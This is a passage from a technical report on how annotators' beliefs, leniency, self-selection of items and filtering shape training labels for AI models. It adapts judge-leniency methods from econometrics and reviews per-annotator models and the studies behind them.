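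Judges on a panel also influence one another, which could distort these figures. Sigstad found that when the first-voting judge in São Paulo is stricter by ten percentage points, the second judge votes for the prosecution 7.6 points more often. Two judges on the same three-judge panel disagreed in only 0.6% of cases, whereas their records as first voters imply that they would disagree in at least 7% if they decided alone. But this influence seems to suppress both kinds of disagreement about equally. Using crime types and who had appealed, Sigstad calculated that at least 3.9% of disagreements violate monotonicity in first votes, and at least 3.3% in votes on the same panel. Annotators who label separately would avoid the problem.

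The judges in the three main courts decided questions of law rather than fact, which is a more serious difference from labeling. Sigstad therefore added Norwegian criminal appeals, which are essentially retrials, and São Paulo trials of public officials. In these courts, between 11% and 15% of disagreements between two judges ran against their usual order, similar to the share in the main courts. However, the Norwegian sample has 96 cases and the São Paulo sample has only five, although each of those five had more than 20 judges.

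Even a clear violation of monotonicity doesn't show that judges hold different beliefs. Sigstad's *Are strict judges always strict?* gives the example of a judge who is tough on drug offenses but lenient toward white-collar crime. She may think that drugs do more harm. An annotator who is cautious only about medical claims would violate monotonicity in the same way, without believing anything unusual. Some violations may also be slips, since each judge voted only once on each case.

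### Running the usual tests without the case numbers

When only one judge decides each case, researchers can't count violations of strict monotonicity, so they look for indirect signs. Sigstad checked how well this works by deleting the case identifiers from his data and treating each vote as a separate, randomly assigned case. He then ran the standard tests on courts where he already knew that over a third of the split cases violated strict monotonicity.

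Researchers often test whether judges who are strict in other kinds of cases are also strict in, say, drug cases. They were, for all four crime types in São Paulo and all five constitutional amendments in the US Supreme Court data. This test can detect only kinds of cases in which the usual ranking of judges by strictness does not hold across the court as a whole.

Another test compares judges who are next to each other in the strictness ranking, separately for each kind of case. On the panels with the most cases, the judge ranked as stricter was more lenient in five of 16 comparisons in São Paulo and 13 of 40 in the US Supreme Court. The only statistically significant reversal was in Fourth Amendment cases, where Justice Stevens, usually stricter than Justice Ginsburg, was more lenient. It was no longer significant after correcting for testing many differences at once.

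Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, propose a joint test of monotonicity and the exclusion restriction. If both hold, defendants' average outcomes should vary smoothly with the judge's strictness, so the defendants of two equally strict judges should have the same average outcome. Sigstad had no outcomes for his cases, so he simulated them with an effect of 1 where monotonicity held and −1 where it failed, which should make violations easy to notice. The test rejected the assumptions when he pooled all the panels, but pooling requires a further assumption that fails in these data. When he ran the test on each panel separately, it did not reject the assumptions for any of them.

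Sigstad concludes that these tests are too weak to detect the violations in his data at his sample sizes. Passing them is therefore poor evidence of a common ranking, especially in a real study with one vote per case. Such a study would have far less data than Sigstad, who kept every judge's vote on every case.

Coulibaly and colleagues offer a stronger test that uses all the relevant information in single-judge data. Applied to labels, it checks that the share of claims both labeled "true" and answered "true" by the model never falls as annotators become more lenient, and it makes similar comparisons for the other combinations of label and answer. When they applied the test to court data, it rejected the leniency design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. A rejection doesn't show whether monotonicity or the exclusion restriction failed. Even this test could not detect the disagreement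 between Fay and Gus when the model responds to both sides' claims in the same way, because their labels and answers are exactly what two people in full agreement would produce.

A researcher who sorts the claims by the side they favor would notice the reversal, since Fay accepts every claim in one group and none in the other. But the researcher has to suspect beforehand that the side matters, and record it for each claim. If nobody has thought to look for a particular misconception, the researcher has no such category to sort by.

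### Why estimates can survive many violations

Leniency estimates usually combine many decision-makers, so it may not matter much if one of them accepts a case that a more lenient one rejects. Frandsen and colleagues propose a weaker condition, average monotonicity, under which the estimate is still a proper weighted average of effects. For labels, this condition requires that, for every claim on which annotators differ, those who would accept it are on average at least as lenient overall as those who would reject it.

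Sigstad's appendix gives the weight that two-stage least squares puts on the effect for each kind of case. With labels in place of decisions, it is

weight(i) = Cov(p(a), L(i, a)) / Var(p(a)),

where p(a) is annotator a's overall rate of "true" labels, and the covariance and variance are taken across annotators. The weights average 1 over all claims. Suppose five annotators have rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. These are the weights for four possible claims.

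| Annotators who would record "true" | Strict monotonicity | Average monotonicity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 | Holds | Holds | 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 | Fails | Holds | 2 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | Fails | Fails | −3 |
| All five, or none | Holds | Holds | 0 |

The annotator with a rate of 0.4 accepts the claim in the second row, while the one with a rate of 0.5 rejects it. The claim still gets a positive weight because the annotators who accept it have an average rate of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for those who reject it. Only the claim in the third row gets a negative weight.

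In Sigstad's courts, the negative weights add up to between 0.01 and 0.09. Suppose a decision has an effect of 0.6 in the cases with negative weights and 0.3 in the rest. In São Paulo, where the negative weights add up to 0.09, the estimate would be 1.09 × 0.3 − 0.09 × 0.6, or about 0.27, close to 0.3. For Fay and Gus, with 55 and 45 claims, the negative weights add up to 4.5. Hiring 500 people like Fay and 500 like Gus would not change that figure.

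The estimates based on judges are robust because the judges differ a lot in strictness and there are at least five of them. Sigstad found that negative weights were a bigger problem in smaller groups drawn from the same panels. For pairs of São Paulo judges with similar strictness (a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.10), the negative weights averaged 0.83. Annotation projects often have many more than five people, which helps if their unusual beliefs are varied enough to offset one another. But annotators' overall rates may also be close together, and Sigstad found the worst negative weights among judges with similar rates.

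### Decision-makers who differ in skill

In *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, Mungan (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt even average monotonicity. He considers Bayesian judges, who start with a presumption, update it on the evidence and choose the best decision given their updated belief. He proves that their decisions violate average monotonicity if the signals they receive are symmetric and their presumptions are not strong.

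For example, suppose 60% of claims are true and two annotators each get a signal about every claim. One annotator's signal is right 90% of the time and the other's 70%, whether the claim is true or false. Both know this base rate, but it isn't enough to outweigh either signal, so they record whatever their signal indicates.

| Claims | Share | "True" from the more skilled annotator | "True" from the less skilled annotator |
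|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| False | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 58% | 54% |

The more skilled annotator is slightly more lenient overall but much stricter on false claims. The leniency estimate gives true claims a total weight of 0.60 × 0.20/0.04 = 3 and false claims a total weight of 0.40 × (−0.20)/0.04 = −2. The estimate would be badly wrong if labels affected the model's answers to true and false claims differently. They might well do so, since false labels may change the model's answers less than true labels do if the model has its own information about the claims.

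In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) estimated that differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Less skilled radiologists diagnosed it more readily because they were less sure what they saw and considered a missed case worse than a false alarm. A difference in how well people form beliefs can therefore look like a difference in caution.

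Sigstad's results suggest that Mungan's conditions don't describe most judges, because average monotonicity failed in only 4% to 11% of split cases. Judges may have strong presumptions, or their differences in strictness may matter more than their differences in skill. But annotators who check facts are closer to Mungan's model than judges who interpret the law, because each claim has a right answer that some people are better at finding. The small weights found in courts are therefore only weak evidence that the weights would be small for labels.

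### What shared claims add

If annotators label some of the same claims, a researcher can test whether they share a common ranking and differ only in strictness by counting the claims that each alone accepts. Suppose Ana and Ben, who each have a misconception, both label all 100 claims. Ana alone accepts 20 claims and Ben alone accepts ten. Under a common ranking, the stricter annotator would accept no claim that the other rejects, apart from slips. If each of them slipped on 3% of labels, Ben alone would accept only about two claims because of slips, so slips can't plausibly explain ten. Having them label some claims twice would show whether 3% is realistic.

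Kolesár and colleagues show how much even a little of this information can add. Using data on New York City bail judges, they asked what would happen if the strictest 90% had to release as many defendants as the most lenient 10%. With random assignment and the exclusion restriction alone, the data put no limit on the misconduct rate of the newly released defendants, because the strict judges might release only people whom no judge currently releases. The researchers got informative limits after using Sigstad's panels to estimate how often the two groups of judges would disagree. A company that tells its strict annotators to accept more claims would have the same trouble predicting which labels will change, unless it has some claims that more than one annotator labeled.

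Shared claims also let researchers compare how annotators rank the claims by probability, if annotators state probabilities as well as labels. Dana and Eli would rank the claims in the same order despite their different cutoffs, even if one of them habitually wrote 0.7 where the other wrote 0.6. Fay would rank the government's claims highest and Gus would rank them lowest. An annotator who is cautious only about medical claims would rank the claims as others do but reject more of the medical ones. This comparison is derived by reasoning and still needs testing with real annotators, but it addresses the main weakness of counting labels, which is that a violation may reflect values instead of belief.

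Finally, the researcher can estimate the effect of labels on the model separately for different claims. With both labels for all 100 claims in the uneven example, she knows which claims only Fay accepts and which only Gus accepts. If she flips a coin to choose between their labels, she can compare the model's answers within each group. With enough claims, she would recover the effects of 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.49 over the contested claims, instead of the −0.5 from the leniency design. To estimate the effect for one particular claim, she would need to train the model several times with each label, because she sees its answer under only one label in a single run.

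## What happens when annotators choose their own items?

Many annotators can choose which items they label, whereas judges usually can't choose their cases. Crowd platforms let workers skip tasks they dislike, and chatbot users who rate responses have often written the prompts themselves. As a result, two annotators' labels may differ because they chose different items rather than because they hold different beliefs.

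Suppose Ana and Ben divide up the 100 claims from the earlier example. Ana likes the subject of her misconception, so she picks all 20 claims that repeat it and 30 true ones. Ben gets the other 30 true claims and the 20 plainly false ones. Ana labels all of hers "true" and Ben labels 30 of his 50 "true", so their rates are 1.00 and 0.60. The gap of 0.40 is twice what random assignment would give on average. Because each claim has only one label, we can't detect this error from the labels.

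The labels also become worse training data. Under random assignment, Ben would get about ten of the misconception claims and label them "false". When annotators choose their own items, all 20 enter the training data as "true", and no label contradicts them.

### Choosing by truth and choosing by match

The gap between Ana's and Ben's rates has two parts:

gap = (annotator effect on Ana's claims) + (Ben's rate on Ana's claims − Ben's rate on his own claims).

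Ben's rate on Ana's claims is the share of them he would label "true" if he had them. The table compares the new example with the earlier one, in which a manager gave Ben 50 true claims and Ana the rest.

| | Manager assigns the claims | Annotators choose |
|---|---|---|
| True claims in Ana's set and in Ben's | 10 and 50 | 30 and 30 |
| Annotator effect on Ana's claims | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben's rate on Ana's claims minus his rate on his own | −0.80 | 0 |
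| Observed gap | −0.40 | 0.40 |

The manager's gap is wrong because Ben's claims are more often true. When Ana and Ben choose for themselves, 60% of the claims in each set are true, so even a researcher with an answer key might think the sets comparable. The error here comes from which annotator labels which claims. Replacing Ben with Ana would change 40% of the labels in Ana's set and none in Ben's, because she picked every claim on which they disagree.

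When annotators choose items that suit them, their choices can also hide a difference in belief. If Ben likes correcting misconceptions and takes those 20 claims, leaving Ana the plainly false ones, both have a rate of 0.60 and the gap is zero.

On Community Notes, a program of the social network X, users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites earlier research which found that contributors mostly chose to check posts by their political opponents. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates raters choosing which notes to rate. When the simulated raters preferred to rate notes with the opposite political slant to their own, the program left fewer helpful notes unpublished and published fewer unhelpful ones. So which notes were published depended on who rated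 them, as well as on the raters' opinions.

### When users write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyze this problem for chatbot preferences, where an item is a prompt with two responses and the label records which response the user prefers. They study the effect of the texts and treat the user as a source of distortion, whereas here the annotator's effect is under study. Comparisons between texts and comparisons between annotators both fail if the choice of texts depends on who labels them.

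One of their assumptions is unconfoundedness, which means that the label a user would give to any possible prompt and pair of responses is statistically independent of the prompt and responses she actually gets. Users who write their own prompts violate this assumption, like the medical experts in the earlier example. If a researcher records the relevant trait, she can weaken the assumption and require independence only among users with the same value of that trait.

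She then also needs overlap, which means that users with each value of C must have some chance of labeling every kind of item:

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1.

The example of Ana and Ben shows why overlap matters. Suppose the researcher knows which claims are true, plainly false or misconceptions, and compares the two annotators within each group. They agree on the true claims. But Ana has labeled no plainly false claims and Ben has labeled no misconceptions, so the researcher can't compare them in the other two groups, even though she knows exactly how their sets differ.

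Two users rarely label exactly the same text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only overlap in the features that affect preferences, such as topic or tone. Partial overlap can still reduce accuracy. In one experiment, they made preferences depend on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions, then varied the correlation between these features in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs like those in training, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the two features conflicted.

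Their main experiment concerns users with different goals. They used a public dataset in which some people had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The helpfulness group mostly wrote requests for assistance, and the harmlessness group wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Other researchers had added synthetic labels that judge each group's conversations by the other group's goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore mix matched and mismatched examples in any proportion. They define

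ρ = P(type of prompt matches the labeler's goal).

At ρ = 1, every annotator labels only the prompts typical of their own goal, as in the original data. At ρ = 0.5, prompts and goals are unrelated, as they would be under random assignment.

They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 examples at each of six values of ρ. The base model receives the labeler's goal as an extra input. The multihead model first summarizes the text without using the goal, then passes the summary to a separate output for each goal. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the labeler's goal from the summary, and training rewards summaries that make this prediction less accurate. This should discourage the model from using the type of prompt as a substitute for the labeler's goal. The table shows accuracy on new examples for four of the six values of ρ.

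| ρ | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When there is no overlap (ρ = 1), all three models score below 55% on mismatched examples, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model does worst in this case, though it is the best of the three at every other value of ρ. A better architecture helps a model use the mismatched examples it has, but it can't make up for having none.

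Accuracy rises slightly on matched examples while it collapses on mismatched ones. A developer who lets users choose their prompts and tests the model on data collected the same way would therefore see only the small improvement.

Even with the small overlap at ρ = 0.9, the adversarial model regains about half of the accuracy it loses between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1. A developer could reach ρ = 0.9 by assigning a fifth of the items at random and letting users choose the rest, since half of the random items would be mismatched.

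The experiment is about goals rather than beliefs. It is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the models are given each labeler's goal, while nobody would have told a model that Ana holds a misconception. The mismatched labels are also synthetic, so the exact percentages may not carry over to people.

### Skipping, dropping out and routing

Even when items are assigned at random, annotators may not finish all of them. Community Notes raters can skip anything that looks difficult. Wack and colleagues collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note, and assigned each post at random to two of 382 survey participants, who rated how believable the claim was and how hard it would be to check. Users had proposed a similar number of notes for hard and easy claims, but the leading note on a post had about 6.5 fewer ratings for each additional point of difficulty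 on the five-point scale. A note became public for 9.3% of the posts that participants found easiest to check and 5.0% of those they found hardest.

Participants also found the hard claims more believable, so voluntary labels may be scarcest on claims that people tend to get wrong, where a direct translator and a human simulator would differ. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two participants who saw each post barely agreed on its difficulty (0.075, where 1 is perfect). Each participant also rated both difficulty and believability, so the link between the two may partly come from how people use rating scales.

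Drop-out creates similar gaps. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people annotated Icelandic blog comments. The mean was 114 annotations per person, but the median was 27.5, and later tasks got fewer labels. The paper suggests showing the tasks in random order. This would spread the missing labels more evenly, but the people who stay to the end might still differ from those who leave early.

Companies often hand out batches instead of single items. If the 100 claims come in ten batches of ten and each of two annotators gets five at random, the assignment is still fair on average. But if the claims involving the misconception fill two batches, one annotator or the other will get both 44% of the time. The researcher's standard errors should reflect ten randomly assigned units, not 100. Labels within a batch can also affect one another. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025)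 warns that annotators are more likely to choose a label they have used recently.

Other companies deliberately send medical claims to doctors and legal claims to lawyers instead of assigning them at random. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a recommender system that considers annotators' mood and fatigue when choosing who labels an item. Such routing may well improve the labels, but because it matches annotators to items, a difference between a doctor's labels and a lawyer's no longer shows what would happen if they swapped claims.

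### Changes in a rater's state

Even with random assignment, an annotator may judge a claim differently after six hours of work than at the start. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long exposure to distressing material may change raters' preferences. They suspect that raters under strain reward responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They call it a "rater state confound" when a label reflects the rater's condition rather than a stable judgment of the responses.

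In their simple model, if a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift changes the probability of preferring a response by δ, the average preference changes by f × δ. With their illustrative values of 0.20 and 0.15, a response that would win half its comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. If raters who work together also have correlated shifts, more labels add less precision than they would if the raters were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

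Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the researchers cite no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels. They suggest looking for drift in labels within work sessions and for simultaneous changes across raters. Labels that stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes would count against the hypothesis.

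Shuffling the claims separately for each annotator only partly solves the problem, because a distressing claim can affect Ana's labels on the claims that follow it. The notation L(i, a) assumes that her label on one claim doesn't depend on the others she has seen. If all the annotators work under the same strain, comparing them can't reveal how it shifts their labels.

### Removing annotators who disagree

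Many projects drop annotators who agree too little with their colleagues. This filters annotators by the disagreement that the researcher wants to study. Suppose a pool has one person like Ana and nine like Ben, and all of them label the same 100 claims. Ana agrees with each of the others on 80% of the claims, and the others always agree with one another. A rule that removes anyone below 90% average agreement removes Ana, and the remaining labels show no disagreement about the misconception. If the pool instead has nine people like Ana and one like Ben, the same rule removes the person like Ben, who is the only one who is right about the misconception.

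A researcher also can't use agreement alone to distinguish Ana from a careless annotator who shares Ben's beliefs but makes mistakes on a fifth of her labels, since both match Ben 80% of the time. Having each of them label the same claims twice could reveal the difference, because the careless annotator would contradict herself on about a third of the claims.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 survey questions. The researchers ranked annotators by average agreement and by two more complex reliability measures, then removed the lowest-ranked. The filters often removed genuine annotators who disagreed. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved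 the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers labeled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random.

Those tasks asked for opinions, so annotators could legitimately disagree. On factual claims, a dissenter may be wrong. A company that wants accurate labels then has good reason to drop her, but a researcher who wants to measure the effect of false beliefs has to keep her. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating spam from systematic disagreement between groups of annotators. The method recovers most of the true labels in simulations, but some items may have too few annotators from the minority group to distinguish spam from real disagreement.

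Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) show how to check the effect of an exclusion rule in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They compared two ways of scoring search rankings against the judgments of 46 paid annotators. A separate team could exclude people for failed attention checks or low agreement, but not for reasons that involved either scoring method. The team excluded one further annotator, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

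The check is reassuring for that study, but it is weak evidence about agreement rules in general because it involved only 14 reviews, compared with the 933 that the researchers kept. Their attention checks are a better model for research on belief because they detect obvious errors, which indicate carelessness, rather than disagreement with colleagues, which may indicate a different belief. The researchers inserted off-topic documents into some reviews and discarded a review if the annotator rated such a document as relevant.

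### Repairing the assignment

A company that can't assign every item at random can still assign items at random within groups of annotators, such as doctors or lawyers, but comparisons within a group are fair only if that assignment really is random. *Patent Examiner Specialization*, by Righi and Simcoe, found strong evidence that patent examiners specialize even within fairly uniform units. The specialization was weaker among applications in the same technological subclass, but it was still present. More specialized examiners also granted fewer patents. Narrower groups therefore reduce the problem but don't guarantee a fair comparison, and they leave fewer annotators to compare in each group.

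A balance test checks whether annotators received similar items, using characteristics the items had before anyone labeled them. If the researcher has recorded which claims repeat the misconception, she will notice that Ana has all 20. Random assignment would produce that less than once in ten million times. If she has recorded only which claims are true, she will find 30 true claims in each set and miss the problem. Passing a balance test shows only that the recorded characteristics are balanced.

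Studies of judges and examiners usually test whether lenient decision-makers get different cases from strict ones, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that their estimator, UJIVE, can also be used for this test. A test based on leniency isn't enough for studying beliefs. If the two partisans, Fay and Gus, each choose the 50 claims that favor their own side, both label every claim "true", so they are equally lenient even though their claims are completely different. The researcher should also compare the annotators' items directly, for example by shuffling annotators' names among the items and checking whether the items differ more between annotators under the real names than under the shuffled ones.

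Shared items can help a researcher detect selection that nobody thought to record. Ana and Ben could choose most of their claims but both label 20 that the researcher picks at random. On those 20, the researcher would expect a gap of about 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.09. If the gap on the claims they chose is 0.40, she has reason to suspect selection. The shared claims also give her an estimate of the gap that doesn't depend on their choices.

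In a large pool, shared items must connect all the annotators, either directly or through other annotators. If doctors share items only with doctors and lawyers only with lawyers, the two groups can't be compared. Indirect comparisons also become less precise as the chain between annotators gets longer. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.09, a comparison through four links has a standard error of 0.18. Giving everyone the same small random set of items avoids chains, but 500 annotators labeling 20 shared claims each would need to produce 10,000 labels for that set alone.

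Without planned overlap, a researcher has to use whatever overlap occurs, which can mean discarding most of the ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared Community Notes written by the authors' AI system with notes written by people. The AI notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51, which lowers a note's score. Li and Bakker therefore repeated the comparison using only raters who had rated every note on a post, which reduced the number of ratings from 108,169 to 13,721. In this subset, the AI notes had a higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18, whereas the original scores had been nearly equal.

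The researchers compared notes using the same set of raters. A study of annotators would instead compare people using the same set of items, with a similar drawback. These raters had also chosen to read every note. They resembled other raters in political leaning and in how often they rated notes helpful, but they may have differed in ways nobody measured.

The remaining fix is to analyze claims by the annotator they were assigned to, even if someone else labeled them. Medical researchers similarly analyze patients by assigned treatment when some stop taking a drug, because comparing only those who continue would undo the randomization. No published study appears to have applied this method to annotators' beliefs, so the following example is derived rather than taken from a study. Ana and Ben are each assigned 30 true claims, ten plainly false ones and ten misconceptions. Ana passes ten of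 her claims to Ben.

| Claims that Ana passes on | Gap by who labeled the claim | Gap by original assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly false | 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Misconceptions | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |

If Ana skips the plainly false claims, comparing claims by original assignment gives the correct gap of 0.20, because she and Ben would label those claims the same way. If she skips the misconceptions, her false belief affects none of the labels. The comparison then correctly gives zero for the effect of assigning claims to her, but it can't show how she would have labeled the misconceptions. The gap of 0.25 is close to 0.20 only by coincidence.

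Companies can cause the same loss by replacing annotators' work. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI systems that grade text, other annotators redid the work of anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks. If a company replaces Ana's labels with Ben's because she disagrees too often, the original assignment will show that she was given the claims but not what she believed about them. The company needs to record the original assignment and keep the labels it rejects, as Schmidt and colleagues did with the 14 reviews.

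## How does a model trained on each annotator's labels reveal belief effects?

In most labeling projects, each annotator labels only a small share of the items, so a researcher comparing Ana and Ben on a claim usually has a label from at most one of them. A per-annotator model, which learns to predict each annotator's labels separately, can estimate any missing label. The difference between its predictions for Ana and Ben estimates the annotator effect on that claim.

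This difference doesn't show whether labelers' beliefs affect a model's own answer when someone asks whether the claim is true. To find that out, the researcher has to train separate models on labels from annotators with different beliefs and compare their answers.

### One output for each annotator

A per-annotator model starts with an encoder, a network that turns the text of item i into a list of numbers, h(i), representing its content. All annotators share the encoder, but each has her own output layer, called a head. The head for annotator a multiplies the numbers in h(i) by a set of weights w(a), adds a constant c(a), and converts the result into the probability p(i, a) that she would label the item "true":

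log [p(i, a) / (1 − p(i, a))] = w(a) · h(i) + c(a).

Training adjusts the encoder and the heads to reduce

loss = Σ ℓ(L(i, a), p(i, a)),

where the sum covers only the pairs of items and annotators for which a label exists. The penalty ℓ is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. A claim that Ana never labeled adds nothing to her part of the loss. Her head therefore learns only from her own labels, while the encoder learns from everyone's.

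Xu and Jurgens describe a variant for projects with thousands of annotators who label a few items each. Each annotator gets an embedding instead of a head. The embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns during training and combines with h(i) in an output layer shared by all annotators.

Early neural models of this kind were built to get better answers from unreliable labelers. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, gave a separate head to each of 31 doctors who had graded photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The doctors agreed with one another 55.4% of the time and with their own earlier grades 70.7% of the time. The researchers combined the heads' predictions into one diagnosis, using a learned weight for each head. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, wanted to preserve disagreement instead of resolving it before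 training. One of their models had a head for each of 18 annotators who had labeled 27,665 social media posts for hate speech.

Rodrigues and Pereira (2017) proposed a more restrictive design in *Deep Learning from Crowds*. Their network first produces a single answer, which for true-or-false claims would be a probability s(i) that the claim is true. A small "crowd layer" for each annotator then converts s(i) into a prediction of her label. With two possible labels, this layer can make one annotator stricter than another or reverse her labels, but every prediction still depends on the claim only through s(i). The design thus assumes a common ranking of the claims, much like the leniency design. It could accommodate Ana's misconception by treating the claims it affects as borderline. If Ben has a different misconception, no single ranking fits them both, and separate heads are a better choice.

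### Estimating labels that nobody collected

For two separate heads, the difference in log-odds on an item is

[w(a) − w(a′)] · h(i) + [c(a) − c(a′)].

If each number in h(i) averages zero over the items, the second bracket is a general difference in leniency (the annotator component of a label), and the first term is a difference that depends on the item's content (the annotator-by-item component). Slips follow no pattern in the content, so they mostly average out with enough labels.

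Suppose Ana and Ben each label a random 50 of the 100 claims from the earlier example. About ten of the 20 misconception claims go to Ana, who labels them "true", and ten to Ben, who labels them "false". If the encoder represents those 20 claims similarly, Ana's head will tend to predict "true" for the ten she didn't label. On one of them it might give 0.85 while Ben's gives 0.10, for an estimated annotator effect of 0.75. Without these heads, random assignment with one label per claim could identify only the average effect of 0.20. The extra information comes from the assumption that people treat similar claims alike. The model would miss Ana's false belief about an isolated claim unless she had labeled that claim.

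The estimate also needs random assignment or overlapping items. If Ana chooses all 20 misconception claims, Ben labels none of them, so his head can only extrapolate from his labels on other items. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's model with separate outputs was barely better than guessing in that situation.

Even an annotator with many labels may have too few of the relevant kind for a model to learn from. Davani and colleagues also trained heads for 82 annotators who had marked emotions in online comments. In the training data, 29 of them had fewer than 1,000 labels each, and six had fewer than 100. The emotions were rare (annotators marked fear in 1.6% of comments on average), so some heads had no positive example of an emotion and couldn't learn when their annotators would mark it.

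Even when an annotator has provided some labels of the right kind, her head may stay too close to the average. Modelers often encourage this, because using other annotators' labels improves predictions for people with few labels. Xu and Jurgens call it partial pooling and report that it is common. Suppose a head's prediction for misconception claims is a weighted average of the annotator's own rate of "true" labels, with weight n/(n + k), and the pool's rate, with weight k/(n + k), where n is her number of labels on such claims and k is the strength of the pooling. Ana labels all of these claims "true", Ben labels none of them "true", and the pool labels 10% "true". With n = 10 and k = 10 for both annotators, Ana's head predicts 0.55 and Ben's predicts 0.05. The predictions differ by 0.50, although the annotators' own rates differ by 1.

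The pool's rate cancels in the subtraction, so the gap is n/(n + k) times the real difference. With two labels each it would be 0.17, and with 50 it would be 0.83. A small gap between heads can therefore mean that two annotators agree or that they labeled too little. To find out which, a researcher can have both annotators label some random claims and leave those labels out of training. If the heads predict an average gap of 0.50 on claims where the real gap is 1, the model understates differences by half.

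Even if the heads are accurate, the gap between Ana's head and Ben's reflects differences in caution and effort as well as belief. To isolate belief, the researcher could train one head per condition instead of one per person. One head would predict the labels of annotators randomly assigned a supporting document, and the other would predict the labels of those who were not. If the model also predicts stated probabilities, she can divide the document's effect on labels by its effect on belief for each kind of claim. For example, a document might raise stated probabilities by 0.25 on both medical and physics claims, but raise the probability of a "true" label by 0.10 on medical claims and 0.25 on physics claims. The effects of belief on labels would then be 0.4 for medical claims and 1.0 for physics claims. This extension is a derivation and assumes, as before, that the document affects labels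 only through belief.

### Do the heads differ in the way the people do?

Researchers usually judge these models by how well they predict labels, which is weak evidence about the differences between heads. On the hate speech posts, Davani and colleagues' model with shared layers predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 63.2 out of 100, against 60.9 for a separate model per annotator. Its heads also tended to disagree more on posts that divided the annotators. But predicting where people disagree is easier than predicting who will take which side, and a model that predicted the amount of disagreement directly, without data on who gave which label, matched actual disagreement about equally well, with a correlation of 0.47.

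Models trained on individual annotators' labels can also all end up giving the most common answer. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each annotator's labels for the same hate speech data and took a majority vote of the predictions. The vote's accuracy of 91.49% and average F1 score of 47.77 match those of a program that labels every post "not hateful". Their preferred method, training on soft labels that record how annotators split, came closer to the spread of human labels on all four datasets they tested. However, a 50–50 split gives the same soft label whether Ana said "true" and Ben "false" or the other way round, so soft labels can't show the effect of replacing one annotator with the other.

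Grouping annotators is another way to deal with sparse labels. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed on the items both had labeled, used these rates to sort the annotators into a few groups, and trained one head per group. They studied 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, and could compare groups with individuals in 15 of them.

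The model scored higher with one head per group than with one head per annotator in 11 of the 15 datasets. The gain was largest for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where the F1 score rose from 25.1 to 62.5. One of that dataset's 11 annotators gave 7,982 labels and another gave 676.

Belay and colleagues scored every model against the majority label, so these gains don't show that the heads capture what individuals think. Grouping could help a study of belief if several people share Ana's misconception, because their combined labels would give one head enough to learn from. But if Ana is grouped with people like Ben, the group's majority label replaces hers. Agreement also depends on how strictly people label, so Dana and Eli could end up in different groups despite having identical beliefs.

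*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tests more directly whether a model reproduces differences between people. Besides the VariErr data, it uses R2, in which four annotators judged how closely two questions paraphrase each other and explained their scores. Annotators' writing habits were even more distinct in R2 than in VariErr. The average effect size in R2 was 0.129, compared with 0.007 after the researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item. A single explanation was weak evidence of who wrote it. In VariErr, a classifier picked the right annotator 56.5% of the time from one response, but 96.4% of the time from the average of 50.

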